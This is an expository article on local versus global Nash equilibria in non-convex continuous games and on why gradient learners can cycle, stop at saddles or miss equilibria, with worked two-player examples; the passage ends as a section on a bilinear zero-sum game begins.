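# Local and global Nash equilibria in non-convex games, and why gradient learning can miss them

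## Nash equilibrium, its local version, and the gradient field of a game

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. John Nash introduced the idea in 1950 for games in which each player has a finite list of moves. In a continuous game, a strategy is a number or a list of numbers, such as a price, a thermostat setting, or the weights of a neural network. If the outcome depends smoothly on those numbers, a player can look for improvements by gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks. The player repeatedly makes the small change to its own numbers that would lower its loss fastest.

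Machine learning contains many games of this kind. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each learner descends its own loss, and each step changes the others' losses. A gradient describes a loss only near the current point, so the most we can reasonably expect these learners to find is a local Nash equilibrium, a point where no player gains by making a *small* change to its own strategy. A single learner with a single loss reliably reaches the corresponding point, a local minimum, but several learners may circle without settling, move away from an equilibrium, or stop where one of them could still improve.

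### Games with convex losses

Take a game with $n$ players. Player $i$ picks a vector $w_i$ from a strategy set $X_i$, and the full list $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ is a strategy profile. Write $w_{-i}$ for everybody's strategies except player $i$'s. Each player has a loss $\ell_i(w_i, w_{-i})$, which it wants to make small. (Much of the literature has players maximise a payoff or return, which is a loss with its sign reversed.) The loss may depend on the whole profile, but player $i$ controls only $w_i$. A profile $w^*$ is a **global Nash equilibrium** if, for every player $i$,

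$$\ell_i(w_i^*, w_{-i}^*) \le \ell_i(w_i, w_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for all } w_i \in X_i.$$

A Nash equilibrium is "global" if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, however large the change. It need not be good for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners confess at the only equilibrium, although both would do better if both stayed silent.

A game may have no such equilibrium if players cannot randomize their strategies. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) gives the classical guarantee, which relies on convexity. Stated for losses instead of payoffs, it assumes that each player's loss is convex in that player's own strategy. This means that, with the other players' strategies fixed, the graph of the loss between any two of its points never rises above the straight line joining them. If the strategy sets are also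 convex and compact (closed and bounded, for lists of numbers) and the losses are continuous, an equilibrium exists. The proof uses the fact that when a loss is convex, any point between two best replies is also a best reply, so each player's best replies form a convex set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others, which is an equilibrium.

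Convexity also removes the difference between local and global. Suppose a faraway strategy $w_i'$ had a lower loss than $w_i^*$. Then for every $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\ell_i\big((1-t)w_i^* + t w_i',\, w_{-i}^*\big) \le (1-t)\,\ell_i(w_i^*, w_{-i}^*) + t\,\ell_i(w_i', w_{-i}^*) < \ell_i(w_i^*, w_{-i}^*).$$

When $t$ is small, the left-hand side is the loss after a small step towards $w_i'$, and it is already lower than the current loss. So a player that cannot lower its loss by a small change cannot lower it by any change, and derivatives at the current point are enough to show that no strategy in the entire set would do better.

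Under a stricter condition, Rosen proved that there is only one equilibrium and that players who adjust their strategies along their own gradients converge to it from any starting point. That condition concerns all the players' gradients jointly. It is tempting to read it as "each loss is strictly convex in its owner's strategy", but this is not enough, as a small example from Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, makes plain. Betty and Sue occupy adjoining rooms, and heat leaks between them. Their losses are

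$$\ell_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}u_1^2 - u_1u_2, \qquad \ell_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}u_2^2 - u_1u_2.$$

Each player's loss is strictly convex in her own setting. Betty's best reply is to match Sue's setting $u_2$, and Sue's is to match Betty's setting $u_1$, so every profile on the line $u_1 = u_2$ is a global equilibrium.

### What remains without convexity

*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that the losses in a game between neural networks need not be convex in any of the parameters, so a Nash equilibrium in the parameters is not guaranteed to exist. A point where no player gains from a small change in its own parameters may also fail to be a Nash equilibrium, because a larger change could still help one of them.

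A weaker existence result holds without convexity. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that if the strategy sets are compact and the losses continuous, an equilibrium exists in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the ordinary strategies, called pure strategies, and players now care about their expected loss. Expected loss is linear in a player's own distribution, so playing each of two distributions with probability one half gives the average of their expected losses. Since linear functions are convex, expected loss is convex in that distribution even when the original loss is not convex. Distributions over a continuum form an infinite-dimensional space, so Glicksberg had to extend Kakutani's theorem to cover it.

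The theorem helps less with neural networks than it seems to. It requires bounded weights, which is a mild condition. The larger difficulty is that a mixed strategy here is a distribution over weight vectors, so playing it means drawing an entire network at random before each game. A single network with random outputs, such as a poker network that bluffs one time in ten, is still a pure strategy in parameter space. Ordinary gradient training keeps one weight vector per player, so it cannot represent or converge to a mixed equilibrium that spreads its probability over several distant networks.

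### Local equilibria and how to test for them

A profile $w^*$ is a **local Nash equilibrium** if each player $i$ has some neighbourhood $U_i$ of its own strategy $w_i^*$ such that

$$\ell_i(w_i^*, w_{-i}^*) \le \ell_i(w_i, w_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for all } w_i \in U_i.$$

A local Nash equilibrium is strict if the inequality is strict for every $w_i \ne w_i^*$ in the neighbourhood. If each $U_i$ is the player's whole strategy set, the definition becomes the global one. The neighbourhoods can be arbitrarily small, although work on how hard such points are to compute usually fixes a radius and a tolerated gain instead. As in the global definition, players deviate one at a time, so there is no condition on what happens if two of them move together.

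Economists had reached a similar notion by studying firms that know the demand for their product only near the current state of the market, as in *Limited Knowledge of Demand and Oligopoly Equilibria* (Bonanno and Zeeman, 1985). *Oligopoly Equilibria When Firms Have Local Knowledge of Demand* (Bonanno, 1988) then required each firm to be at a local maximum of its profit. It gave one duopoly with local equilibria but no Nash equilibrium, and another with neither.

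Checking the definition directly means comparing losses over a whole region, a task that Ratliff and colleagues regard as generally intractable. They replaced it with conditions on derivatives at a single point, which follow from expanding a player's loss for a small change $\delta$ of its own strategy:

$$\ell_i(w_i^* + \delta, w_{-i}^*) \approx \ell_i(w^*) + \nabla_i \ell_i(w^*)^{\mathsf T}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla^2_{ii}\ell_i(w^*)\,\delta.$$

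Here $\nabla_i$ means the gradient with respect to player $i$'s own variables, and $\nabla^2_{ii}$ is the matrix of second derivatives in those variables, the player's own curvature. If the gradient term is not zero, the player can gain by a small step against it. If the gradient is zero but the loss curves downward in some direction, the player can gain by stepping that way. At any local equilibrium, then, every player's own gradient is zero and its own curvature matrix has no negative eigenvalue. (This assumes that the strategies lie in the interior of their sets. At the edge of a bounded set a player may want to move further and be unable to.)

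In the other direction, if every player's own gradient is zero and every own curvature matrix has only positive eigenvalues, then the profile is a strict local Nash equilibrium. Papers on this topic call such a profile a differential Nash equilibrium. The necessary condition also allows zero eigenvalues, in which case second derivatives are not enough to tell whether the profile is a local Nash equilibrium. For example, the losses $x^4$ and $x^3$ both have zero slope and zero curvature at $x = 0$, but only $x^4$ has a minimum there.

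That undecided case hardly ever arises in arbitrary smooth games. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *Genericity and structural stability of non-degenerate differential Nash equilibria*, proved that the test identifies every local equilibrium in an open and dense set of games. Open means that a game with this property keeps it under any small enough smooth change to the losses, and dense means that a game without it can gain it through an arbitrarily small change. Counting equations makes the result plausible. If the players have $m$ variables between them, setting each player's gradient in its own variables to zero gives $m$ equations in $m$ unknowns, which typically have isolated solutions. Zero curvature in some direction would also require the determinant of a player's curvature matrix to vanish. That makes $m+1$ equations in $m$ unknowns, which have a common solution only by coincidence.

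Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is $f$ and the other's is $-f$, need a separate proof. They have measure zero among all games, so a statement about almost all games could be false for every zero-sum game. Mazumdar and Ratliff (2020) gave this proof in *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria in 'Almost All'*. It starts from the fact that a typical smooth function $f$ has a non-singular matrix of second derivatives at each critical point.

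"Almost all" refers to the set of all smooth losses, and games between networks are a special family within it, so the result may not hold for them. Some networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying the weights going into one of these units by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. The loss is therefore constant along a curve of weight settings, and the player's curvature matrix at an equilibrium has a zero eigenvalue (barring units with all their weights at zero). Such a player can be at a local equilibrium but not at a strict one. The test still suits games written down by hand and games whose parameters contain no such redundancy.

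Betty and Sue's game shows another gap in the test, which does not arise with a single loss. Every point on their line of equilibria passes, since each own curvature equals 1, but none of these strict equilibria is isolated. They are also fragile. If we add $\varepsilon u_1$ to Betty's loss, for any nonzero $\varepsilon$, however small, the two gradient conditions become $u_1 - u_2 + \varepsilon = 0$ and $u_2 - u_1 = 0$. These contradict each other, so no equilibrium remains. To exclude such cases, Ratliff and colleagues add a condition on a matrix that covers all the players together and also governs how gradient learners behave.

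### The game gradient and the game Jacobian

Collect each player's gradient of its own loss with respect to its own variables in one long vector, the **game gradient**:

$$\xi(w) = \big(\nabla_1 \ell_1(w),\ \nabla_2 \ell_2(w),\ \dots,\ \nabla_n \ell_n(w)\big).$$

A profile with $\xi(w) = 0$ is a critical point. Every local equilibrium in the interior is one, and so are many points that are not equilibria. The matrix of derivatives of $\xi$ is the **game Jacobian** $J$. With two players it has four blocks:

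$$J = \begin{pmatrix} \nabla^2_{11}\ell_1 & \nabla^2_{12}\ell_1 \\ \nabla^2_{21}\ell_2 & \nabla^2_{22}\ell_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal blocks of $J$ give the curvature of each player's loss in that player's own variables. The off-diagonal blocks measure how one player's gradient changes when another player moves. With one player, $J$ is the Hessian, the symmetric matrix of second derivatives of a single function. With several players, the rows come from different losses, so $J$ need not be symmetric and its eigenvalues may be complex. In general, $\xi$ is not the gradient of any single function, and no common quantity falls with every step.

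If $J$ is non-singular at a point that passes the equilibrium test, then that equilibrium is isolated, and a slightly altered game has exactly one equilibrium nearby. Betty and Sue's Jacobian has rows $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ and determinant zero, which is why a whole line of equilibria could exist and then disappear. Rosen's condition for a unique equilibrium can also be stated using $J$. If each player's loss is convex in that player's own strategy, it is enough that $J + J^{\mathsf T}$ has only positive eigenvalues at every profile. Betty and Sue's game fails this condition because its $J + J^{\mathsf T}$ has an eigenvalue of zero.

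In simultaneous gradient descent, all players take a step of size $\gamma$ at the same moment:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma\,\xi(w_t).$$

No player needs to know another player's loss. Near a critical point $w^*$, the game gradient is approximately $J(w^*)$ times the distance from it, so a small displacement $\delta_t$ evolves as $\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \gamma J)\,\delta_t$. A component of the displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ therefore gets multiplied by $1 - \gamma\lambda$ at each step. Since

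$$|1 - \gamma\lambda|^2 = 1 - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda) + \gamma^2|\lambda|^2,$$

the component shrinks for small enough $\gamma$ exactly when the real part of $\lambda$ is positive. The largest workable step is just under $2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)/|\lambda|^2$, which becomes very small when the imaginary part of $\lambda$ dwarfs the real part.

Critical points can be classified by what learners do near them. A critical point is an **attracting point** if every eigenvalue of $J$ there has positive real part. Learners that start close enough and take small enough steps then converge to it. A critical point is a **strict saddle** if some eigenvalue has negative real part. Any nearby starting points that still lead to a strict saddle lie on a lower-dimensional surface, which a random start misses with probability one. If no eigenvalue has negative real part but some have real part zero, the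 linear approximation does not determine whether nearby learners converge.

Neither notion mentions equilibrium. The equilibrium test uses only the diagonal blocks of $J$, one player at a time, while the learning process depends on the eigenvalues of the entire matrix. When each player has a single variable, one can see the whole relation at a glance. Write

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}.$$

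A critical point passes the equilibrium test when $a > 0$ and $d > 0$. It attracts gradient learners when $a + d > 0$ and $ad - bc > 0$. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) uses these standard trace and determinant conditions to map out such games. The interaction between the players affects stability only through the product $bc$. If $bc$ is positive, a move by player 1 induces a response from player 2 that pushes player 1 further in the same direction. Once $bc$ exceeds $ad$, this feedback outweighs the players' own curvatures, and learners leave the point even if it is an equilibrium. If $bc$ is negative, the response pushes player 1 back, and strong enough feedback can hold the pair at a point where $a$ is negative, which is a local *maximum* of player 1's own loss.

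The conditions partly overlap. The trace of $J$ is the sum of its eigenvalues, and at a point that passes the test this sum is positive because every diagonal block has positive trace. At least one eigenvalue therefore has positive real part, so no such equilibrium repels in every direction. Borderline cases aside, it is either an attracting point or a strict saddle, and *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) starts from this division. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strict saddle is impossible. With one variable per player, $c = -b$, so the determinant $ad - bc$ equals $ad + b^2$, which is positive when $a$ and $d$ are. Mazumdar and Ratliff proved the same for any number of variables per player. The off-diagonal blocks cancel in $J + J^{\mathsf T}$, leaving only the players' own curvatures, and these force every eigenvalue of $J$ to have positive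 real part. The result does not cover equilibria with zero curvature, which can behave quite differently.

Step sizes can also affect whether an equilibrium is attracting. Giving player 2 a step $\tau$ times as large as player 1's multiplies the second row of $J$ by $\tau$. If each player has one variable, an attracting equilibrium that passes the test stays attracting, because the trace $a + \tau d$ and determinant $\tau(ad - bc)$ stay positive. Chasnov and colleagues note that this is no longer guaranteed when players have several variables.

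### A game with two local equilibria and no pure global one

All these definitions come together in a game with two variables. Player 1 chooses a number $x$, player 2 a number $y$, and the losses are

$$\ell_1(x,y) = (x^2-1)^2 + 0.2\,xy, \qquad \ell_2(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-x)^2.$$

The first term of $\ell_1$ has two equally deep wells, at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, with a hump between them. The second term gives player 1 a slight preference for the well on the opposite side from $y$. Player 2 only wants to match player 1. The game gradient and Jacobian are

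$$\xi = \begin{pmatrix} 4x(x^2-1) + 0.2y \\ y - x \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 12x^2 - 4 & 0.2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting $\xi$ to zero gives $y = x$ and $x(4x^2 - 3.8) = 0$, so the three critical points are the origin and $x = y = \pm 0.975$. At the origin, player 1's own curvature is $-4$, so player 1 is at a local maximum of the function it is minimizing, and the origin is not an equilibrium. The eigenvalues of $J$ there are about $-3.96$ and $0.96$, so the origin is a strict saddle, and learners avoid it.

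At $x = y = \pm 0.975$ the own curvatures are 7.4 and 1, both positive, so both points are strict local Nash equilibria. The eigenvalues of $J$ are about 7.4 and 1.0, so both points also attract nearby gradient learners for any common step size below about 0.27. Learners that start at $(x, y) = (0.5, 0)$ converge to the positive equilibrium, and those that start at $(-0.5, 0)$ converge to the negative one.

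At the positive equilibrium, player 1's loss is about 0.19. If $y$ stays at 0.975 and player 1 jumps to $x = -1.02$, its loss drops to about $-0.20$, a gain of about 0.39. This gain is also the profile's exploitability, the amount that players could gain by switching to their best replies, because player 2 is already playing its own. Player 1 can't get there through a sequence of small improvements, because its loss would climb to about 1 as it crossed the hump. By symmetry, player 1 can make the same gain by jumping from the negative equilibrium. Any pure global equilibrium must also be a local one, and neither local equilibrium is global, so the game has no pure global equilibrium. If the players could always find their best replies, player 1 would jump to the far well, player 2 would follow, player 1 would jump back, and the cycle would repeat forever.

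If both variables are restricted to the interval from $-2$ to 2, Glicksberg's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium. In it, player 1 picks $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ with equal probability, and player 2 plays $y = 0$. Given $y = 0$, player 1's loss is $(x^2-1)^2$, which is zero at $x = \pm 1$ and positive everywhere else. Given player 1's mixed strategy, player 2's expected loss is $(y^2+1)/2$, which is smallest at $y = 0$. This equilibrium is unique because player 2's best reply to any distribution of $x$ is its mean. A positive $y$ would send player 1 to the negative well for certain, and a negative $y$ would send it to the positive one, so $y$ must be 0. Gradient learners cannot settle into this equilibrium because they hold one value of $x$ at a time. At $x = 1$, $y = 0$, player 2's gradient is $-1$, so $y$ immediately moves towards $x$.

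This example also illustrates the warning about the word "global". At the mixed equilibrium the expected losses are 0 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2, a total of 0.5. At either local equilibrium they are about 0.19 and 0, so the total is lower there, even though a player could gain by making a large deviation. The lowest total, about 0.17, occurs at $x = 0.954$, $y = 0.763$ and at its mirror image. Neither point is an equilibrium of any kind, since player 2 would move closer to $x$.

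## One learner and one loss: why gradient descent finds local minima

A game with one player is an ordinary minimisation problem. The game gradient $\xi$ is the gradient of a single loss $\ell$, the game Jacobian $J$ is the Hessian of $\ell$, and a local Nash equilibrium is a local minimum. Gradient descent on such a loss nearly always ends at a local minimum. Because the loss falls at every step, the learner must settle at a critical point, and almost no starting point leads to a strict saddle.

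### The loss as a measure of progress

Suppose the gradient cannot change too quickly, so that for some number $L$ and all points $u$ and $v$,

$$\|\nabla\ell(u)-\nabla\ell(v)\| \le L\,\|u-v\|.$$

Such a gradient is $L$-Lipschitz, and $L$ bounds the loss's curvature in every direction. The loss therefore never rises above the parabola of curvature $L$ that touches it at the current point. For any step $\delta$,

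$$\ell(w+\delta) \le \ell(w) + \nabla\ell(w)^{\mathsf T}\delta + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|^2.$$

Gradient descent takes $\delta = -\gamma\nabla\ell(w)$. Substituting this gives the **descent inequality**:

$$\ell(w_{t+1}) \le \ell(w_t) - \gamma\Big(1-\frac{\gamma L}{2}\Big)\|\nabla\ell(w_t)\|^2.$$

If $\gamma$ lies between 0 and $2/L$, the bracket is positive, so the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. Cycles are impossible because the loss at every earlier point is higher than the current loss. With $\gamma = 1/L$, the inequality implies that each step lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla\ell\|^2/(2L)$. The total decrease is at most $\Delta$, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, so the squared gradient norms over the whole run sum to at most $2L\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is finite, the gradient must tend to zero.

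Gradient descent can fail to converge even when the gradient shrinks to zero. On the loss $e^{-x}$, the gradient keeps shrinking while $x$ goes to infinity. On a loss with a whole circle of critical points, the learner might keep moving round the circle in ever smaller steps. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, gives conditions that exclude both cases. The loss must be twice continuously differentiable, and the set of points below any loss level must be compact, which holds if the loss grows without bound in every direction. The loss must also either have isolated critical points or be analytic (equal to a convergent power series near each point). Gradient descent then converges to a single critical point from any starting point if $\gamma < 2/L$.

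In this result, $L$ only has to bound the curvature where the loss is no higher than at the start, because the learner never leaves that region. The result therefore covers polynomials such as $x^4$, whose curvature is unbounded, but starting further out requires a smaller step.

People who train neural networks routinely break the step-size condition. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) documented that when every step uses the full training set, the loss goes up and down over short stretches but falls steadily over long ones. In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) describe the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian as climbing during training until it reaches $2/\gamma$, then hovering there. On a parabola with more curvature than $2/\gamma$, the learner would overshoot by more at each step and diverge.

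The loss $e^{-x}y^2$, an example from *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026), shows how a learner can escape a region where the curvature is too high for its step size. The curvature in $y$ is $2e^{-x}$. While that exceeds $2/\gamma$, each step flips the sign of $y$ and makes it larger. But each step also increases $x$ by $\gamma e^{-x}y^2$, so wide swings in $y$ quickly push the learner towards larger $x$, where the curvature is lower and the swings die down. So for networks, the descent inequality is an idealisation, although the loss still falls on average.

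### Why almost no start leads to a strict saddle

A critical point may be a local minimum, a local maximum or a saddle. With one player, the eigenvalues of $J$ are real, and a strict saddle is a critical point where the loss curves downward in at least one direction. This definition includes any local maximum with downward curvature. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that gradient descent with $\gamma < 1/L$, started at a random point drawn from any distribution with a density, has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle.

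The simplest example is a quadratic loss, $\tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i w_i^2$, with some $\lambda_i$ negative. As in the previous section, each step multiplies coordinate $i$ by $1-\gamma\lambda_i$, which is below 1 if $\lambda_i$ is positive and above 1 if it is negative. The learner reaches the saddle at the origin only if every coordinate with a negative $\lambda_i$ starts at exactly zero. These starting points form a lower-dimensional subspace, which a random start misses.

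A general loss is only approximately quadratic near a strict saddle, so Lee and colleagues use the stable manifold theorem, a standard result about applying a map repeatedly. The theorem gives a neighbourhood $B$ of the saddle and a curved surface $W$ through it, such that any run that stays in $B$ forever lies on $W$. At the saddle, $W$ is tangent to the directions in which the loss does not curve downward. The loss curves downward in at least one direction, so $W$ has fewer dimensions than the space around it and therefore has zero volume.

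This covers starts inside $B$, but a random start may lie anywhere. A run that converges to the saddle must enter $B$ and stay there after some number of steps $k$, and from then on it lies on $W$. The bad starts are therefore the points that gradient descent carries into $W$ in $k$ steps, for $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. The argument would still fail if gradient descent squeezed a region of positive volume into the thin surface $W$.

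With $\gamma < 1/L$, a gradient step cannot map a set of positive volume to a set of zero volume. If two different points $u$ and $v$ landed on the same point after one step, then $u - v$ would equal $\gamma(\nabla\ell(u)-\nabla\ell(v))$. But that vector has length at most $\gamma L\|u-v\| < \|u-v\|$, a contradiction. The same bound on $\gamma$ makes the matrix $I-\gamma J$ invertible everywhere, so each step has a smooth inverse, and a smooth map sends sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. The bad starts are therefore a countable union of sets of zero volume, which also has zero volume.

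*Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the theorem to saddles that form continuous families. Networks of rectified linear units have such families, because of the rescaling described in the previous section. (These units also put kinks in the loss, and the theorem requires second derivatives.)

*Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) drops the Lipschitz condition and the upper limit on the step size. It shows that for any twice continuously differentiable loss, gradient descent avoids strict saddles at almost every fixed step size. At each point, only finitely many values of $\gamma$ make $I-\gamma J$ singular. For almost every $\gamma$, the matrix is therefore singular only on a set of zero volume, which is enough to rule out the squeezing.

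The qualifier "almost every" is needed because gradient descent can reach a strict saddle from many starting points at particular step sizes $\gamma$. Musat and Boumal construct a loss on the plane that has a strict saddle at the origin and equals $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ outside the disc of radius 2. With $\gamma = 1$, a single step takes every point outside the disc to the saddle. A slightly different $\gamma$ avoids this.

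The word "strict" is also necessary. On the loss $x^3$, gradient descent with a step of at most $1/3$ converges from any start between 0 and 1 to the point 0, which has zero curvature and is not a minimum. A typical smooth loss has no such degenerate points, so if it also meets Letcher's conditions, gradient descent with a small step ends at a local minimum from almost every start.

### A saddle between two minima

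Lee and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the loss

$$\ell(x,y) = \tfrac12x^2+\tfrac14y^4-\tfrac12y^2.$$

One step of gradient descent takes $x$ to $(1-\gamma)x$ and $y$ to $(1+\gamma)y-\gamma y^3$. The critical points are $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 1 and $3y^2-1$. At the origin these are 1 and $-1$, so the origin is a strict saddle. At the other two points they are 1 and 2, so both points are local minima, each with loss $-\tfrac14$.

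If $y$ starts at exactly zero, it stays there while $x$ shrinks, and the learner converges to the saddle. These starts form the $x$-axis, which is only a line in the plane. From any other start, a small enough step preserves the sign of $y$, so the learner converges to $(0,1)$ if $y$ starts positive and to $(0,-1)$ if it starts negative.

Large steps add a few more bad starts. A learner that starts at $y = \pm\sqrt{1+1/\gamma}$, which is about $\pm 3.32$ when $\gamma = 0.1$, lands on the $x$-axis after one step. This step size is too large to satisfy Letcher's condition at that start. Even so, the extra bad starts again form only lines.

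### A local minimum need not be the global one

None of this says which minimum the learner reaches. Take player 1's loss from the two-variable game in the previous section and hold the other player at $y = 1$:

$$\ell(x) = (x^2-1)^2+0.2x.$$

The loss has a minimum near $x = -1.024$, with value $-0.202$, and another near $x = 0.974$, with value $0.197$. A hump of height about 1.0 separates them near $x = 0.050$. With step sizes below about 0.02, no learner that starts in $[-2,2]$ can jump over the hump, so a learner that starts to its right ends in the worse minimum. If the start is uniform on $[-2,2]$, that happens about 49% of the time.

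In some problems, every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict, so avoiding saddles is enough to find a global minimum. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists several, including matrix completion (filling in a table's missing entries) and phase retrieval (recovering a signal from intensities alone). No such theorem covers neural networks in general, and the evidence that local minima are good enough for them is mostly empirical. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) write in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* that the local minima gradient methods find tend to work well on test data.

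Finding a global minimum is NP-hard in general, and the number of evaluations needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, cite a classical bound for losses whose first $p$ derivatives are Lipschitz. In $d$ dimensions, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss can take on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/p}$ evaluations.

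### How long it takes

Reaching a point where the gradient is small takes much less computation. The squared gradient norms sum to at most $2L\Delta$, so at least one of the first $2L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ steps must start from a point with gradient norm at most $\varepsilon$. This bound does not depend on the number of variables, which is a large part of why gradient descent is usable on networks with billions of weights. But dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten multiplies the bound by a hundred.

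Carmon and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate by more than a constant factor for all losses with a Lipschitz gradient, even if it uses randomness and every higher derivative. Their hard examples need more variables as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If the second derivatives are also Lipschitz, more sophisticated gradient methods beat this rate, but the sequel, *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (2017), shows that deterministic ones still need at least about $1/\varepsilon^{12/7}$ gradients. Constraints on the variables do not change the basic $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, note that projected gradient descent, which moves the learner to the nearest allowed point if a step leaves the set, also needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradients.

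A small gradient may mean only that the learner is passing a saddle, and the theorem on saddle avoidance does not limit how long that takes. In the two-minimum example with $\gamma = 0.1$, a small $y$ grows by about 10% per step. A learner starting at $y = 10^{-6}$ needs 121 steps to reach $0.1$, and one starting at $10^{-12}$ needs 266. The wait grows only logarithmically as the starting distance shrinks, so a single saddle rarely causes trouble.

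A sequence of saddles can delay gradient descent exponentially. Du and colleagues built a loss in $d$ variables on which the learner must pass $d$ saddles before it reaches a minimum. While the learner is near one saddle, the coordinate along which it will escape the next one shrinks by a constant factor per step. Each delay is therefore a fixed multiple of the one before, and the total is exponential in $d$. This happens even though the starting point is drawn uniformly from the cube $[-1,1]^d$ and the loss has no extreme slopes or curvatures. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, found exponential delays with only two variables.

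Adding a little noise removes this difficulty. If the learner receives a small random push whenever its gradient is small, it never starts its escape extremely close to the saddle, and each escape takes about as long as the last. Jin and colleagues showed that gradient descent with this noise reaches a point with a small gradient and almost no downward curvature in roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. This is more than the number of steps needed to find a small gradient alone, but only by a factor that grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of variables.

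### Hard at sixty digits, easy at three

In November 2026, Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos proved in *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* that finding an approximate critical point that is not a strict saddle is PLS-hard, even for a loss on the unit square. This seems at first to contradict the claims above. PLS is a class of search problems that can be solved by repeated local improvement, though this may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for its hardest members. The result needs only two variables, so the hardness doesn't come from high dimension. It doesn't come from the boundary either, because the hard losses have all their approximate critical points well inside the square.

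The proof encodes a long discrete search in the loss landscape. A small program assigns a successor to each of $2^n$ numbered nodes, and the task is to find a node where the node numbers along a chain of successors stop increasing. Kontogiannis and colleagues turn each node whose successor is a different node into a valley that leads to the successor's valley. Every critical point along these valleys has a direction of clear downward curvature, except where a chain ends, so finding an approximate minimum means finding the end of a chain.

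To fit about $2^n$ valleys side by side into a unit square, the worst-case construction must make them extremely small and shallow, and the accuracy $\varepsilon$ has to shrink in proportion to $2^{-4n}$. With $n = 50$, that is about $10^{-60}$. Such a number takes only about sixty digits to write down, and an algorithm counts as fast in this theory if its running time is polynomial in the number of digits. Gradient methods instead have running times polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. If the number of steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, an accuracy of $10^{-3}$ takes a million steps, which is routine, but an accuracy of $10^{-60}$ takes $10^{120}$. Nobody trains a network to sixty digits of accuracy, and ordinary losses do not encode worst-case searches.

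The same paper argues that "almost every start" cannot be strengthened to "every start" for rules like gradient descent. On the double well $(x^2-1)^2$, a rule that never moves uphill cannot move right from a point just left of the hump, or left from a point just right of it. If the rule is also continuous, it must stay at the top if it starts there.

### What a second player takes away

Both halves of the single-learner guarantee depend on there being only one loss. Suppose that several players take simultaneous gradient steps. To first order in $\gamma$, player $i$'s loss becomes

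$$\ell_i(w_{t+1}) \approx \ell_i(w_t) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_i\ell_i\|^2 - \gamma\sum_{j\ne i}(\nabla_j\ell_i)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_j\ell_j .$$

The middle term is the improvement from player $i$'s own step. The sum is the effect of everyone else's steps on player $i$. If it is negative and larger in magnitude than the middle term, player $i$'s loss goes up. Smaller steps do not help, because both terms shrink in proportion to $\gamma$. Unless the players' interests align in some special way, no quantity has to fall at every step, so the argument against cycles no longer applies.

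With several learners, $J$ is also no longer guaranteed to be symmetric. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, so near a critical point a single learner's displacement shrinks or grows along fixed directions and never rotates. The eigenvalues are all positive exactly when the loss curves upward in every direction, so the points that attract a single learner are those that pass the test for a strict local minimum. When $J$ is not symmetric, both conclusions can fail. Learners can spiral, or they can settle at a point where one of them is at a local maximum of its own loss, as in the previous section.

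## A two-player zero-sum game in which gradient learners circle the equilibrium

The simplest game in which learners rotate instead of settling has one number per player. Player 1 chooses $x$, player 2 chooses $y$, and the losses are

$$\ell_1 = xy, \qquad \ell_2 = -xy.$$

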